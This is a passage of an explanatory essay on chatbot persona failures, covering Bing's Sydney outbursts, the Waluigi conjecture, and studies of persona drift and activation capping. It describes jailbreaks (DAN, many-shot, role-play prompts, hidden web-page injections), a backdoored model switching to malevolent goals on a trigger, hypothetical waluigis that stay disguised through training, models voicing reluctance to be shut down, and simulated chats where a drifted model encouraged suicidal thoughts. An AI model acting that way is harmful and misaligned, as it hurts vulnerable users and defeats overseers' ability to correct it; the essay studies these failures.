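The fourth condition matters in stranger cases. In one, a Claude model running a vending machine promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. Marks and colleagues attribute such behavior to the many human characters in pretraining data. Nobody seems to have asked the model to play a human, so the first three conditions plausibly hold. But if the customer was only amused, there was no harm and so no accident. Harm need not be physical, though. Shanahan and colleagues worried that vulnerable users who come to believe a chatbot has feelings would be open to emotional manipulation.

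None of the four conditions specifies a cause. A badly chosen reward, too little post-training or an unlucky search result could each lead to an episode that meets all four. So an episode can be a persona selection failure and also belong under one of the three roots in the 2016 paper.

### Characters that somebody asked for

Requested role-play does not meet the second condition. If a novelist asks for a kidnapper's phone call and gets threats, the model has done what the novelist wanted. The same is true of the ideas for revenge that Thompson got by telling Bing to pretend its rules did not apply. But if the novelist says the scene is over and the model keeps making threats, the role-play is no longer requested.

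Roose's conversation is harder to classify. He brought up Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, a part of the personality that people hide, and invited the chatbot to describe its own. It described dark wishes, which is a reasonable response to that invitation. But Roose hadn't asked for the declarations of love that followed, and by his account the chatbot kept returning to the subject after he tried to change it. The early part was therefore closer to requested role-play, while the later part was a persona selection failure, if being told to leave one's spouse counts as harm.

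The invitation probably helped cause what followed. A context full of dark confessions is evidence for a character who would make them, and such a character may do other things the user never wanted. But causing a character to appear is different from asking for it. Every conversation affects which characters are likely to appear, so if influence counted as a request, users would have requested almost everything chatbots write to them.

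A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks tell the model to write as someone without rules, which makes them requested role-play with a worse purpose. A many-shot jailbreak fills the prompt with sample exchanges in which the Assistant complies with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues explain that these samples give the model overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything. The model draws its inference the same way in the insults example. But here the user wanted a compliant Assistant, so the second condition fails, and Amodei and colleagues would treat this as abuse.

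Some jailbreaks use strings of near-gibberish that researchers find by automated search. Marks and colleagues doubt that such a string is evidence about the Assistant's character. They think it exploits a flaw in the network, and they compare this to changing a character in a story by getting the author drunk.

The second condition is met when a stranger hides instructions in a web page that the chatbot retrieves, because neither the developer nor the user asked for the resulting character. All four conditions can then hold even though the episode is an attack, which the 2016 paper treats separately from accidents. News coverage of Sydney is different because the journalists were not trying to steer Bing. If their articles did bring out a hostile character, that would be an accident.

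### Mistakes and broken character

A chatbot can say something false without changing character. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model that was trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup and can't find out the date. When asked who the champions are, it says France, who won in 2018. A helpful and knowledgeable person in 2018 would have said the same, so the model is still writing as the Assistant, with old information. Bing's first mistake about *Avatar* may have been this kind of error. The case for a persona selection failure rests on Bing's later behavior, when it accused the user of deceit and demanded an apology.

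Some errors are too odd for any competent person to make. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suspect that the model was trying to combine two beliefs about the Assistant, that it is knowledgeable and that it answers "no" to simple questions of this type. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, this would be a realization problem, meaning that the model selected the right character but played it badly.

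Sometimes the model stops playing any character. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that a chatbot asked to repeat a word such as "company" many times can eventually produce text that resembles pretraining data. In another of their examples, a user sent only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, and Claude Opus 4.5 responded with many lines of Python. In code, a word in curly brackets often marks where a program will insert text, so the model apparently continued the message as part of a script.

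In both examples the model seems to have stopped writing as the Assistant without starting to write as anyone else, so neither meets the first condition. The output could still do harm, for example by revealing somebody's private details from the pretraining text. That would be a different kind of accident, and better control over the model's persona might not help prevent it.

### How to tell that an outburst is not a persona

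Marks and colleagues discuss what would count as evidence against their persona account, using the example of a story character who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the correct temperature. Both explanations are consistent with the account. Evidence against it would be a number that had nothing to do with the character, for instance because the author was using the digits to send readers a coded message. A single sentence rarely shows which of these is true, so testing the account against an outburst requires evidence beyond the outburst itself.

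One test is to regenerate the reply many times from the same context. Shanahan and colleagues suggest this for false statements, since a model that is making things up will give widely varying answers, while a model playing an honest but misinformed character will give much the same answer each time. The test also applies to hostile replies. A character is a good explanation if the regenerated replies express the same grievance in different words, but not if they are as unrelated as an insult, a recipe and a fragment of code.

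The formula suggests a stricter test. In the invented example, one insult raises the chance of another from 0.4 percent to 23 percent. If insults were isolated glitches, the chance would stay at 0.4 percent. But a rise alone wouldn't establish a persona, because language models also tend to repeat patterns in their context. It would be more informative to check whether the insult also makes other behavior typical of the same character more likely, such as making threats or holding a grudge after the subject changes. If the Assistant's other traits all stay the same, the insult didn't come from a hostile persona.

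Researchers can check the third condition by studying the base model. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) frames the persona selection model as a prediction that studying the base model will explain much of what the post-trained model does, or all of it in the strongest version. If a base model almost never produced anything like the outburst, even when the prompt set up a suitable character, then the character behind the outburst probably came from somewhere other than pretraining.

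Outsiders can't run these tests on Bing's early version of GPT-4, which neither company has released. They can only use the transcripts for a rough version of the test for related behavior. In the *Avatar* quarrel, Bing moved from insisting on the wrong year to condescension, accusations of bad faith and a demand for an apology. The same sort of person would plausibly do all of these things, and the user was becoming more conciliatory at the time, so a character explains them better than simple repetition does. The threat to von Hagen is harder to judge because it came in the first reply. Regenerating that reply a hundred times would have shown whether the model was typically or only rarely hostile in that context.

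## The Waluigi conjecture: does training a good character make its opposite easier to reach?

Microsoft's instructions described a positive, engaging chatbot, but a few users got a vindictive one. This could be chance, since the pretraining text contains many vindictive speakers. In March 2023, Cleo Nardo proposed a more worrying explanation in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, published on LessWrong, an online forum with many posts about AI risk. Nardo proposed that after developers train a language model to have a desirable property, it becomes easier to get the exact opposite out of it.

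The name comes from Nintendo's Mario games, in which the hero Luigi has an evil counterpart called Waluigi. In Nardo's usage, a luigi is a character that is what it appears to be. A waluigi has the opposite traits but can pass for the luigi until something reveals it.

LessWrong's *Waluigi Effect*, a wiki entry from July 2023, defines the effect more loosely as users being able to easily prompt a chatbot to switch to a diametrically opposite personality. The effect certainly exists by that definition, since one well-known jailbreak turned ChatGPT into a rule-breaking character called DAN ("Do Anything Now"). But that doesn't mean training made the switch easier. Training would be partly responsible for the accident only if Nardo's stronger version were true.

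### Why a good character might imply a bad one

Nardo starts from the fact that a model treats everything in its context as text to continue, including the description of its own character. A prompt might describe a character called Jane as perfectly honest, with an IQ of 9,000. On the internet, descriptions like that mostly come from bad fiction, where supposed geniuses make stupid mistakes for the sake of the plot. Adding that the story is completely true doesn't help, because that sentence is part of the text too. So when a developer describes a good character, the model may still continue the text as if the description were unreliable.

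Rules can make a description less believable. In Nardo's main example, Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants and loves bacon and eggs, and Bob eagerly agrees. Someone who opened a novel at this page might guess that Bob is being forced to agree and secretly loves croissants. Similarly, in nonfiction, a forum rule against discussing pink elephants suggests that members have been discussing them. If rules and violations tend to appear together in the training text, a long list of rules like Bing's is some evidence that the character will break them.

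Nardo also argues that traits are complex while their signs are simple. The hard part of specifying a polite, truthful chatbot is picking out politeness and truthfulness from everything else a character could be. Reversing them takes only a minus sign each. In symbols, Nardo writes

$$K(\text{waluigi} \mid \text{luigi}) \ll K(\text{waluigi}),$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest possible description. The waluigi takes far less describing once the luigi is in place. Nardo suspected that a better measure would be $-\log_2 P(X)$, where $P(X)$ is the probability that the model gives to character $X$, so that each halving of the probability adds one bit.

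Some evidence supports the idea that signs flip together. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to insert security flaws into code without telling the user, and it began to behave badly on unrelated subjects. But this doesn't show that GPT-4o's earlier training in good behavior made the flip any easier. A commenter under Nardo's post objected that traits take few tokens to specify when the model already knows them. A prompt that sets up a conversation with Picard, a starship captain in *Star Trek*, takes four tokens, and making him evil takes one more. The sign is then a fifth of the description, or a third if the two tokens that set up the conversation don't count. Nardo's argument works better for a character that pretraining hasn't supplied, as may have been true of the Assistant in early 2023.

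The third reason is that stories pair heroes with villains, and a reader who knows the hero can often guess the villain. *101 Dalmatians* introduces a kind couple who love dogs and want a family, and then Cruella de Vil, who wants the dogs for their fur. This explains why a model might predict that an opposite character will appear somewhere in the text. But Cruella is a separate character, whereas a chatbot that changes sides fits a narrower, though also common, plot in which a trusted character turns out to have been evil all along.

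### Easier than what?

"Easier" can mean more than one thing here. A commenter described a model that starts with equal weights on Luigi, Waluigi and Bowser, an open villain in the Mario games. RLHF eliminates Bowser, but it can't separate the other two if both behave well throughout training, so each ends up with half the weight. Waluigi's weight has risen from a third to a half, but it is still equal to Luigi's.

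Waluigi's weight has risen from a third to a half, as Nardo would predict. But the villains' combined weight has fallen from two thirds to a half, and Waluigi is no more likely relative to Luigi than before. Developers could therefore see fewer bad episodes overall, with disguised opposites making up a larger share of them. Critics who found Nardo's claim bizarre were mostly thinking of the total number of bad episodes. One pointed out that training ChatGPT to be nice had made mean replies harder to get, which made the ones people did get more noticeable.

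### The attractor argument

Nardo went further and conjectured that waluigis are attractors, states that a conversation tends to fall into and stay in. A waluigi can behave well while pretending to be the luigi, but the luigi can't behave badly. If Bob praises croissants once, he can't be the sincere croissant-hater, but he could still be a secret rebel however often he condemns them. Nardo concluded that a long enough conversation will end with the waluigi.

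The asymmetry is real, and it is an extreme form of the slow recovery in the insults example. But it doesn't make the waluigi an attractor. Suppose that a waluigi has a weight of 5 percent and misbehaves in 10 percent of its turns, while the luigi never misbehaves. Suppose also that the persona is fixed, so that the same character writes every turn. After 20 good turns in a row, the waluigi's weight is

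$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9^{20}}{0.05 \times 0.9^{20} + 0.95} \approx 0.006,$$

or about 0.6 percent. Each good turn is only weak evidence against the waluigi, but the evidence adds up.

The rare jumps in the other direction don't change this on average. The chance that the first turn is bad is $0.05 \times 0.1$, or 0.5 percent. If it is bad, the waluigi's weight rises to 100 percent; otherwise it falls to about 4.5 percent. Weighted by their chances, the two outcomes average exactly 5 percent. The same reasoning applies at every later turn, so the waluigi's expected weight stays at 5 percent in text sampled from the model. No matter how long such conversations run, at most 5 percent of them ever reveal a waluigi. A user's messages can raise the weight because the model didn't write them.

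Commenters raised the same objection with a simpler example, and Nardo agreed that the original argument was "sloppy". Nardo also wondered whether "attractor" was the right word, and restated the point to say that a luigi's weight can only grow slowly, while a waluigi's can jump to 100 percent at once.

### Limited memory

Nardo and several commenters tried to rescue the attractor claim by pointing out that a model can read only a limited amount of text at a time. In the simplest setup, the oldest text drops out as new text arrives. Evidence of good behavior drops out with it, so the waluigi's weight stops falling. If the waluigi also stays openly bad after its first bad turn, bad turns soon make up all the text the model can read, and the luigi never returns.

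*Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, which Nardo posted later that month, turns this into a toy model with a friendly token and an unfriendly one, in which every conversation eventually becomes a string of unfriendly tokens. The mathematics is correct, but the process can be extremely slow. With the numbers above and a memory of 20 turns, the waluigi's weight stops falling at about 0.6 percent. The chance of a bad turn is then about 0.06 percent, so the first one comes after around 1,600 turns on average. With a memory of 40 turns, it comes after around 13,000. Most Bing chats lasted one to three turns, so limited memory can't have brought out Sydney.

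Nardo also conceded that waluigis are not the only traps of this kind, or the most likely. For example, a model can get stuck repeating "the dog and the dog and". According to the blog post *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, the most universal trap when two models talk to each other is an endless exchange of goodbyes.

### Characters that change

The conjecture is much more plausible if characters can change during a conversation, as they do in stories. Suppose that a good character has a 1 percent chance of turning bad on each turn, and a bad character has a 0.1 percent chance of turning back. The probability that the character is bad after $n$ turns is

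$$\frac{0.01}{0.011}\left(1 - 0.989^{\,n}\right).$$

That is about 14 percent after 15 turns and 61 percent after 100. The expected weight of the bad character now rises because the model has learned from its training text that good characters sometimes turn bad. But the result depends heavily on how often bad characters become good again. The last column of this table raises that chance to 10 percent per turn.

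| Turns | Share bad if 0.1% turn back per turn | Share bad if 10% turn back per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 4% |
| 15 | 14% | 8% |
| 100 | 61% | 9% |
| Long run | 91% | 9% |

The bad character can fairly be called an attractor at the low return rate, but at the high one the model mostly stays good and has occasional lapses.

Fiction contains changes in both directions. Commenters mentioned villains who reform and gruff characters with hearts of gold. Nardo replied that characters who only pretend to be bad are probably rare, and that they would still deceive people and give out dangerous information. One commenter had ChatGPT's model continue a story about something called VAUNT and reported frequent changes in both directions. VAUNT often took over the world by force, but about half the time it turned benevolent at around the thirtieth event. This informal test used only one story, but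 its results are hard to reconcile with a return rate near zero.

### Sydney and ChatGPT as evidence

Nardo's main evidence for the attractor, that Bing Chat turned hostile in the published transcripts and never turned friendly again, is overstated. Thompson found that Bing often went back to its ordinary voice after a search, and a commenter on Nardo's post had seen the same thing happen after Bing declined to discuss a subject. Recoveries could also be common without appearing in the transcripts, because people who post a chat because it went wrong have little reason to continue until it goes right again.

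Not every Sydney episode was a reversal, either. Microsoft had asked for an "engaging" chatbot, and a declaration of love looks more like an exaggeration of that trait than its opposite. The threats and accusations fit Nardo's account better.

The attractor claim fits ChatGPT badly, and ChatGPT had more training than Bing Chat if Gwern was right about Bing. Nardo wrote a jailbreak in which a rebel tells a character named Chad McCool that he no longer has to obey OpenAI. Several commenters who tried it got one forbidden answer, such as instructions for hotwiring a car, and then refusals. Nardo asked one of them how they knew the refusing character was a luigi and not a waluigi still pretending. The commenter was about 90 percent sure it wasn't a waluigi, because nearly everything ChatGPT wrote was consistent with a helpful assistant. I think the commenter had the stronger argument, because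 if any amount of good behavior can be pretense, a return to good behavior can never count against the theory.

### Whether RLHF makes it worse

Nardo argued that RLHF would fail to remove deceptive waluigis and might make chatbots worse. A waluigi that behaves well while evaluators are watching gets the same scores as a luigi, so training favors both. Nardo also cited experiments by Perez and colleagues, in which larger models and models with more RLHF were more likely to say they did not want to be shut down. As further evidence, Nardo cited janus's observation that trained models can fall into repetitive output.

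The last two are weak. A commenter noted that in the same experiments, RLHF also made models more agreeable, more conscientious and less narcissistic, as the developers wanted. Most of the questions called for a one-word answer, so the results have little bearing on how a character changes over a long conversation. The repetitive models that janus had described turned out not to have been trained with RLHF.

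The argument about scores also has a gap. One commenter imagined a character that acts helpful for a while and then starts ranting about toaster ovens. It would get good scores before the rant, but nobody worries that RLHF will produce it. Training strengthens a character relative to others only if that character affects the scored replies. A waluigi that never shows itself in training therefore gains nothing over the luigi, and training weakens one that does, because it gets low scores. Nardo replied that the surviving waluigis would be the perfectly disguised ones, each waiting for its own trigger phrase.

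Another commenter suggested how such a trigger could survive training. Part of a network might produce good behavior when some internal quantity is positive and bad behavior when it is negative. If the quantity is always positive in training, RLHF never corrects the bad behavior. The commenter had checked parts of this on small systems. For example, a program trained to balance a pole on a cart became incompetent when an extra input moved far outside its usual range. But a waluigi would have to be good at doing the wrong thing, and as someone pointed out in reply, incompetence isn't the opposite of competence.

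A commenter made the more hopeful suggestion of training models on many conversations in which the assistant never turns bad and corrects itself after small lapses. In early 2023 the pretraining text contained few conversations with helpful AI assistants, so models had to guess how one would behave from stories about people and robots. The added conversations could teach a model that plot twists don't belong in this kind of text. In terms of the table, this training would make turning bad rarer and turning back more common.

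### A theorem about opposites

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) proved a version of the effect in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They treat a model as a combination of components with weights that sum to one, but they multiply the components' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, instead of adding them. Their theorem covers cases in which the luigi's weight increases while the model's overall behavior stays nearly the same. Developers do limit how much a model's behavior changes, for example with the $\beta$ penalty in the InstructGPT formula.

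Suppose that the luigi pushes the model's log-probabilities one unit in the good direction, the waluigi pushes them one unit in the bad direction, and a third component has no effect. Raising the luigi's weight by 0.10 would then move the model by about 0.10. If training is allowed to move the model by only 0.02, the waluigi's weight has to rise by about 0.08 to cancel most of that push, and the third component's weight has to fall by about 0.18 to keep the total weight the same. If training is allowed to move the model by 0.10 or more, the waluigi's weight doesn't have to rise.

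The theorem therefore applies only when the good component grows stronger and behavior changes less than that growth alone would cause. Developers train a model to change its behavior, so it's unclear how often both conditions hold. Even when they do, other good components could lose weight instead of the waluigi gaining it.

Lee and colleagues also proved that, for the same small overall change, bringing out the waluigi and then suppressing it can reduce bad outcomes more than strengthening the luigi alone. They describe their analysis as a theoretical baseline and don't claim to have found such components in any actual model.

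### Experiments since 2025

*Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025) contains the closest thing to a direct test of the conjecture. The researchers trained a model on benevolent goals that match those of the good Terminator in *Terminator 2*. After this training, telling the model that the year was 1984 was enough to make it adopt the malevolent goals of the bad Terminator in the first film, which came out that year.

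This is strong evidence that such reversals are possible, but this one depended largely on the films. They show a good and a bad version of the same machine, played by the same actor, and the year indicates which one to expect. The experiment therefore supports Nardo's point about stories much more than the general claim that training any character brings its opposite closer. A customer-service assistant, for example, has no famous earlier film that portrays it as a villain. The model also switched in response to a cue, so the result doesn't show that it would drift into the bad character on its own.

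Post-training can make models respond more strongly to personas in general. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measured how much assigning a persona changes a model's answers, before and after training. Across models, the average effect after training was 0.76 to 4.96 times its earlier size. In OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened 157 of the 171 combinations of persona attribute and task, though the effects of gender shrank in all three tasks. The effects generally kept their direction. These results make it more plausible that a trained chatbot is easy to push into character. However, the study used personas assigned by the researchers, and it didn't test whether training strengthened the effects of opposite characters more than those of others.

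No one seems to have tested that comparison, the core of Nardo's claim. Commenters asked for a test in 2023, and one wanted Nardo to register predictions before running blind tests on base and fine-tuned models. The test would apply the same pressure to the base and fine-tuned versions of a model and check whether training had made the opposite of the intended character easier to bring out, both in absolute terms and relative to other bad characters. It also seems that no one has measured how often a chatbot turns into its opposite and back without being steered, or shown that ordinary RLHF leaves behind a perfectly disguised waluigi.

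## How models lose the intended character in long conversations

Several groups have measured how chatbots lose a character as a conversation goes on, whether or not they turn into its opposite. They call this drift, but they use the word for three different changes. A model can stop following an assigned role. It can slide back from an assigned role to its default character, the Assistant. Or it can slide away from the Assistant toward some other character. Only the third change, which is persona drift in the strict sense, resembles what happened with Sydney.

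### Forgetting an assigned role

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which two copies of the same chatbot talked to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt. For example, one might be told to speak French and the other to always be joyful. To test a copy at a given round, the researchers went back to that point in the finished conversation, replaced the partner's message with a test question, and scored the answer with a short program, for instance one that checked whether it was in French.

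In 200 such conversations, Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own instructions less and less as each one went on. It also began to follow its partner's instructions, which it had never seen and could only infer from the partner's messages. This somewhat supports Microsoft's claim that Bing sometimes reflected the user's tone.

Li and colleagues suggested that models drift because their attention to the system prompt fades. When a language model writes a token, it gives each piece of earlier text a weight, called attention, and the weights add up to one. The researchers tracked the share $\pi$ that went to the system prompt in a smaller model from the same family. This share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. To test their explanation, they raised the share from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1. If $k$ is 0.5, for example,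 a share of 4 percent becomes 20 percent. The model then followed its instructions better but scored lower on a test of general knowledge. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because extra attention to the instructions would probably improve compliance whatever had caused the drift.

Newer models still drift out of their roles. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, by having them play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Every four turns, a panel of models rated the student's symptoms on a clinical scale from 0 to 54. Without intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 turns, meaning the student had become much more attentive than the prompt allowed.

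The researchers compared several kinds of reminder, which they inserted into the model's context for one reply at a time. For targeted corrections, a separate model compared the student's recent behavior with its behavior at the start and wrote a few sentences about which symptoms had become too weak or too strong.

| Intervention | Reduction in the rate of decline | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
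| None | – | 7.6 |
| Two-sentence reminder of the role | 22–27% | 10.6–10.9 |
| Full description of the role again | 35–38% | 12.9–13.2 |
| Targeted correction | 87% | 18.9 |

None of these stopped the decline, perhaps partly because the effect of a reminder wears off quickly. When Leins and colleagues re-sent the full description on a fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.82 points across intervals that contained a reminder and fell by an average of 5.19 across those that didn't. That comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, since the intervals without a reminder include the start of the conversation, before any intervention. Reminders sent on a fixed schedule were not consistently better or worse than reminders sent only after the score had moved.

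Bing's model may sometimes have forgotten its hidden instructions, but that can't explain the threat to von Hagen, which came in the first reply. Forgetting also doesn't explain which character the model plays once the instructions no longer affect it.

### Sliding back to the default assistant

When a thoroughly trained model loses its intended character, the Assistant often takes that character's place. In February 2026, an always-on agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, answered its user's greeting by referring to Paul as someone else. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) traced this to a flaw in the surrounding software, which sent the description of Paul when a session started but not when it resumed. The model still had the conversation history, in which it had been writing as Paul.

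Fraile Navarro had first suspected that many automated status checks in a row, run between the user's messages, had gradually displaced the persona. The experiments ruled this out. None of 20 sessions went wrong when the software sent the description on every turn, but 37 of 40 did when it sent the description only once, and a single status check was enough to trigger the failure. Restoring the description brought Paul back in all ten sessions that tested this.

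The conversation history could maintain the Paul persona for a while after its description disappeared. When a rich exchange with a person came just before the disappearance, the model didn't treat Paul as someone else in any of 20 sessions. But a session could also look normal after the model had lost the persona. In ten sessions where the greeting didn't mention Paul by name, the model replied appropriately but said it was Claude every time Fraile Navarro asked who was speaking.

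The study covers one model family and one software setup. A user who relies on Paul may be misled by this change, but the model shifts toward the character its developer trained, which is the opposite of what happened with Sydney. If Gwern was right that Bing's model had little or no RLHF, it may have had no firm default to return to when its instructions stopped working. This is speculation, but it would make losing a role more dangerous in a lightly trained model than in Claude.

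### Measuring distance from the Assistant

A model's drift away from the Assistant is harder to measure, because the new character could be almost anyone. In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues got around this by measuring how far a model had moved from the Assistant, regardless of which character it moved toward. They studied the open models Gemma 2 27B (Google), Qwen 3 32B (Alibaba) and Llama 3.3 70B (Meta).

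They began with a list of 275 roles, such as editor, jester, oracle and ghost. For each role they wrote five system prompts and combined them with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another model judged whether each answer was in character. While a network writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and the researchers averaged these over the answers that passed, which gave one vector per role. They did the same for answers to the same questions without a role. The Assistant Axis is the difference

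$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \bar{h}_r,$$

where $\bar{h}$ is an average vector of activations and $R$ is the set of roles that the model fully played. The position of a new reply is the component of its activations that lies along $v$. A high value means that the network's activity resembles its activity when it writes as the Assistant.

Lu and colleagues also searched for the direction along which the roles differed most, without specifying which end should be the Assistant. In all three models this direction was similar to the axis. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were near one end, and ghosts, bards and tricksters near the other. This suggests that the axis reflects more than the difference any two groups of answers would produce.

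Pushing the activations away from the Assistant also changed what the models wrote. Qwen normally introduced itself as a language model, even when told to act as a debugger. With a moderate push, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. A strong push often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Base models pushed toward the Assistant wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. The Assistant therefore seems to draw on characters learned in pretraining, and its identity as an AI seems to have been added later.

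The axis is a rough measure because it reduces every possible departure from the Assistant to one number. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis but uses it only as a measuring scale, and doesn't claim that it is the one true direction of the Assistant. In that study, adjusting internal features linked to narrative text also moved the model between the Assistant and role-play. When a model leaves the Assistant, it may therefore be partly switching from answering questions to telling a story.

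### Which conversations cause persona drift

Lu and colleagues next had other models play users in conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each subject. The model under test had no system prompt, and so no assigned role. To make sure the results didn't depend on which model played the user, they repeated the experiment with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each in that role.

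In coding and writing conversations, the tested models drifted slightly but stayed within the Assistant's normal range. They drifted much farther in therapy-like conversations and philosophical conversations about AI. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users.

A statistical summary of the user's latest message alone accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 percent in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Checklists, technical questions and requests for edits kept models near the Assistant, while emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its inner experience and requests for a particular literary voice moved them away.

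This bears on whether Sydney emerged because of long sessions or because of what users wrote. In these experiments, the content of the messages mattered a great deal, and there was little sign that drift increases with length alone. Length and content are still connected, because people rarely begin a chat with their most intimate or probing message. A cap on turns could help by ending conversations before users send such messages, but it wouldn't protect a user who opened with one.

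It also means that models can return to the Assistant character. In one test, the researchers told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information, and its activity moved far from the Assistant. After the user asked enough ordinary questions about trading and research, its activity returned to the normal range. Qwen had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions, but it now refused about half the time when asked how to get a fake passport. Like the recoveries Thompson saw with Bing, this counts against the claim that a bad character, once revealed, stays permanently.

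### The link to harmful replies

A model that has drifted from the Assistant persona may still be harmless. To test whether drift is connected to harmful replies, Lu and colleagues assigned a model a role and asked an unrelated question, then made a harmful request, such as asking for help with a ransomware attack. They used 2,750 openings and 440 harmful requests. The farther the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the model complied with the harmful request, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Distance accounted for roughly 15 to 27 percent of the variation in harmful replies, and much of the remaining variation depended on the character. Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon complied more often.

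The researchers supplied the roles in this test, so the result doesn't directly show what happens when a model drifts by itself. The evidence on that is a few simulated conversations, which the researchers chose because they might go wrong. In one, a user came to believe that Qwen was conscious. Qwen hedged at first, but by the time the user mentioned that family members were worried, it was replying, "You're touching the edges of something real". In another, Llama began by describing itself as a source of assistance, then claimed a special bond with a distressed user, and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

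These conversations are much like Roose's. The model starts in the intended character, the talk turns to feelings or to the model's inner life, and the model ends up as an intimate companion the developer never intended. The conversations also show that this can still happen to models with far more post-training than Bing's may have had, though they don't show how often it does.

### Limiting movement along the axis

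Lu and colleagues then tried to prevent the drift by changing the activations directly. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum value $\tau$ for the position along the axis. At chosen layers of the network, it replaces the activations $h$ with

$$h - v \cdot \min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0\big),$$

where $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the position and $v$ has length one. If the minimum is 5 and the position is 7, the second term is zero and nothing changes. If the position is 3, the formula adds $2v$ and brings it back up to 5. The researchers set the minimum near the Assistant's typical value and applied it at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

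Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 percent, though the announcement from Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, gives the figure as roughly 50 percent. Capping did not lower overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and a few scores rose slightly.

The 60 percent reduction applies to jailbreaks that told the model to play a harmful character, which had worked between 65 and 89 percent of the time. Roughly a quarter to a third of attempts would still work after a reduction of that size. Lu and colleagues tested capping against drift in ordinary conversation only in the simulated cases. Capping prevented the harm in each one, and the models instead suggested that the users seek contact with other people. But the researchers replayed the same user messages, whereas a real user would have responded to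 the new replies.

Capping could also have drawbacks that those four tests would miss. None of them measured how well a model writes fiction or plays a role on request, and a model has to leave the Assistant persona to do either well. With capping, Qwen would still take on a role, but it steered the broker's customer toward legal alternatives. The method only works for someone who can change the network's activations, so a company that builds its product on another company's model usually can't use it. Lu and colleagues did not test it on frontier models or on models trained to reason at length.

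### Drift in long coding sessions

Four months later, *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reported drift in coding, where Lu and colleagues had found stability. Volunteers donated 57 long sessions of real work in which a coding agent had read files, run tools and edited programs. The researchers copied a session's context at some point, added an unrelated personal question such as "What's your favorite programming language?", and discarded the copy after the model answered. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length.

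After filler, a model would typically reply that it had no preferences, but after a real session it might choose Python and explain why. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual assistant manner. Ding and colleagues tested 23 models from 10 organizations on one session of 9,643 agent steps. For 17 of them, the score was at least 0.30 points lower after the session than after filler. Neither the developer nor whether a model was built for reasoning predicted the size of the drop. In an extension from September 2026, the score dropped by 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and hardly at all for GPT-6, with Claude Fable 5.1 in between, so newer models are not always steadier.

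Both results can hold because the two studies measured different things. Lu and colleagues examined a model's internal activity while it answered coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues examined the style of its answer when someone interrupted the coding with a personal question. A model can stay near the Assistant while it fixes a bug and still give a more personal answer afterward than it would have at the start. Such personal questions also resemble the ones that moved models away from the Assistant in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

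The change Ding and colleagues found was also milder. The models continued to identify themselves as AI assistants, and a helpful colleague could easily prefer Python, so the drift may be mostly a less guarded style. The size of the effect also depended on which model scored it. Across all 57 sessions, five judge models disagreed on whether the average change was positive or negative, though they agreed on which models changed more than others. Measurements that needed no judge also showed a change. After the representative session, Anthropic's models often broke an instruction to output only a single command, and some other companies' models wrote far longer answers than after filler.

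Differences in length probably don't explain the conflict between the studies. Some models in Ding and colleagues' study drifted almost immediately and others within tens of steps. Across all sessions, the drift was present at the earliest checkpoint and declined slightly afterward.

### Summaries and reminders

When a coding session outgrows the amount of text a model can read, the software usually replaces the older part with a summary. Ding and colleagues compared the drift just before and just after 169 such summaries and found an average change of −0.03 points, which is too small to matter, so the summaries did not give the model a fresh start. This may be because a summary of a coding session is still text about coding. The exact details of the history don't seem to be important, since text from an unrelated session produced about as much drift as the model's own history.

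A single reminder of about 78 tokens, placed just before the question, did much more. With it, nearly all the models scored close to the maximum. But the reminder described the model as an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, which more or less supplies the answer to a question about its favorite programming language. Ding and colleagues also found that a similar message that didn't mention identity was equally good at restoring compliance with output formats on a separate set of tasks. They concluded that the reminder resets a model's behavior generally rather than correcting drift specifically.

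The coding reminder may have worked better than the reminders to the simulated student because it returned the model to a manner it already had, while the student was a role the model had to keep up against its training. It may also have helped that the coding test came right after the reminder, though Ding and colleagues did not see the effect fade over the stretches they tested. Neither study used a hostile character, so it is uncertain whether a reminder would have turned Sydney back into Bing Search.

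### Models talking to each other

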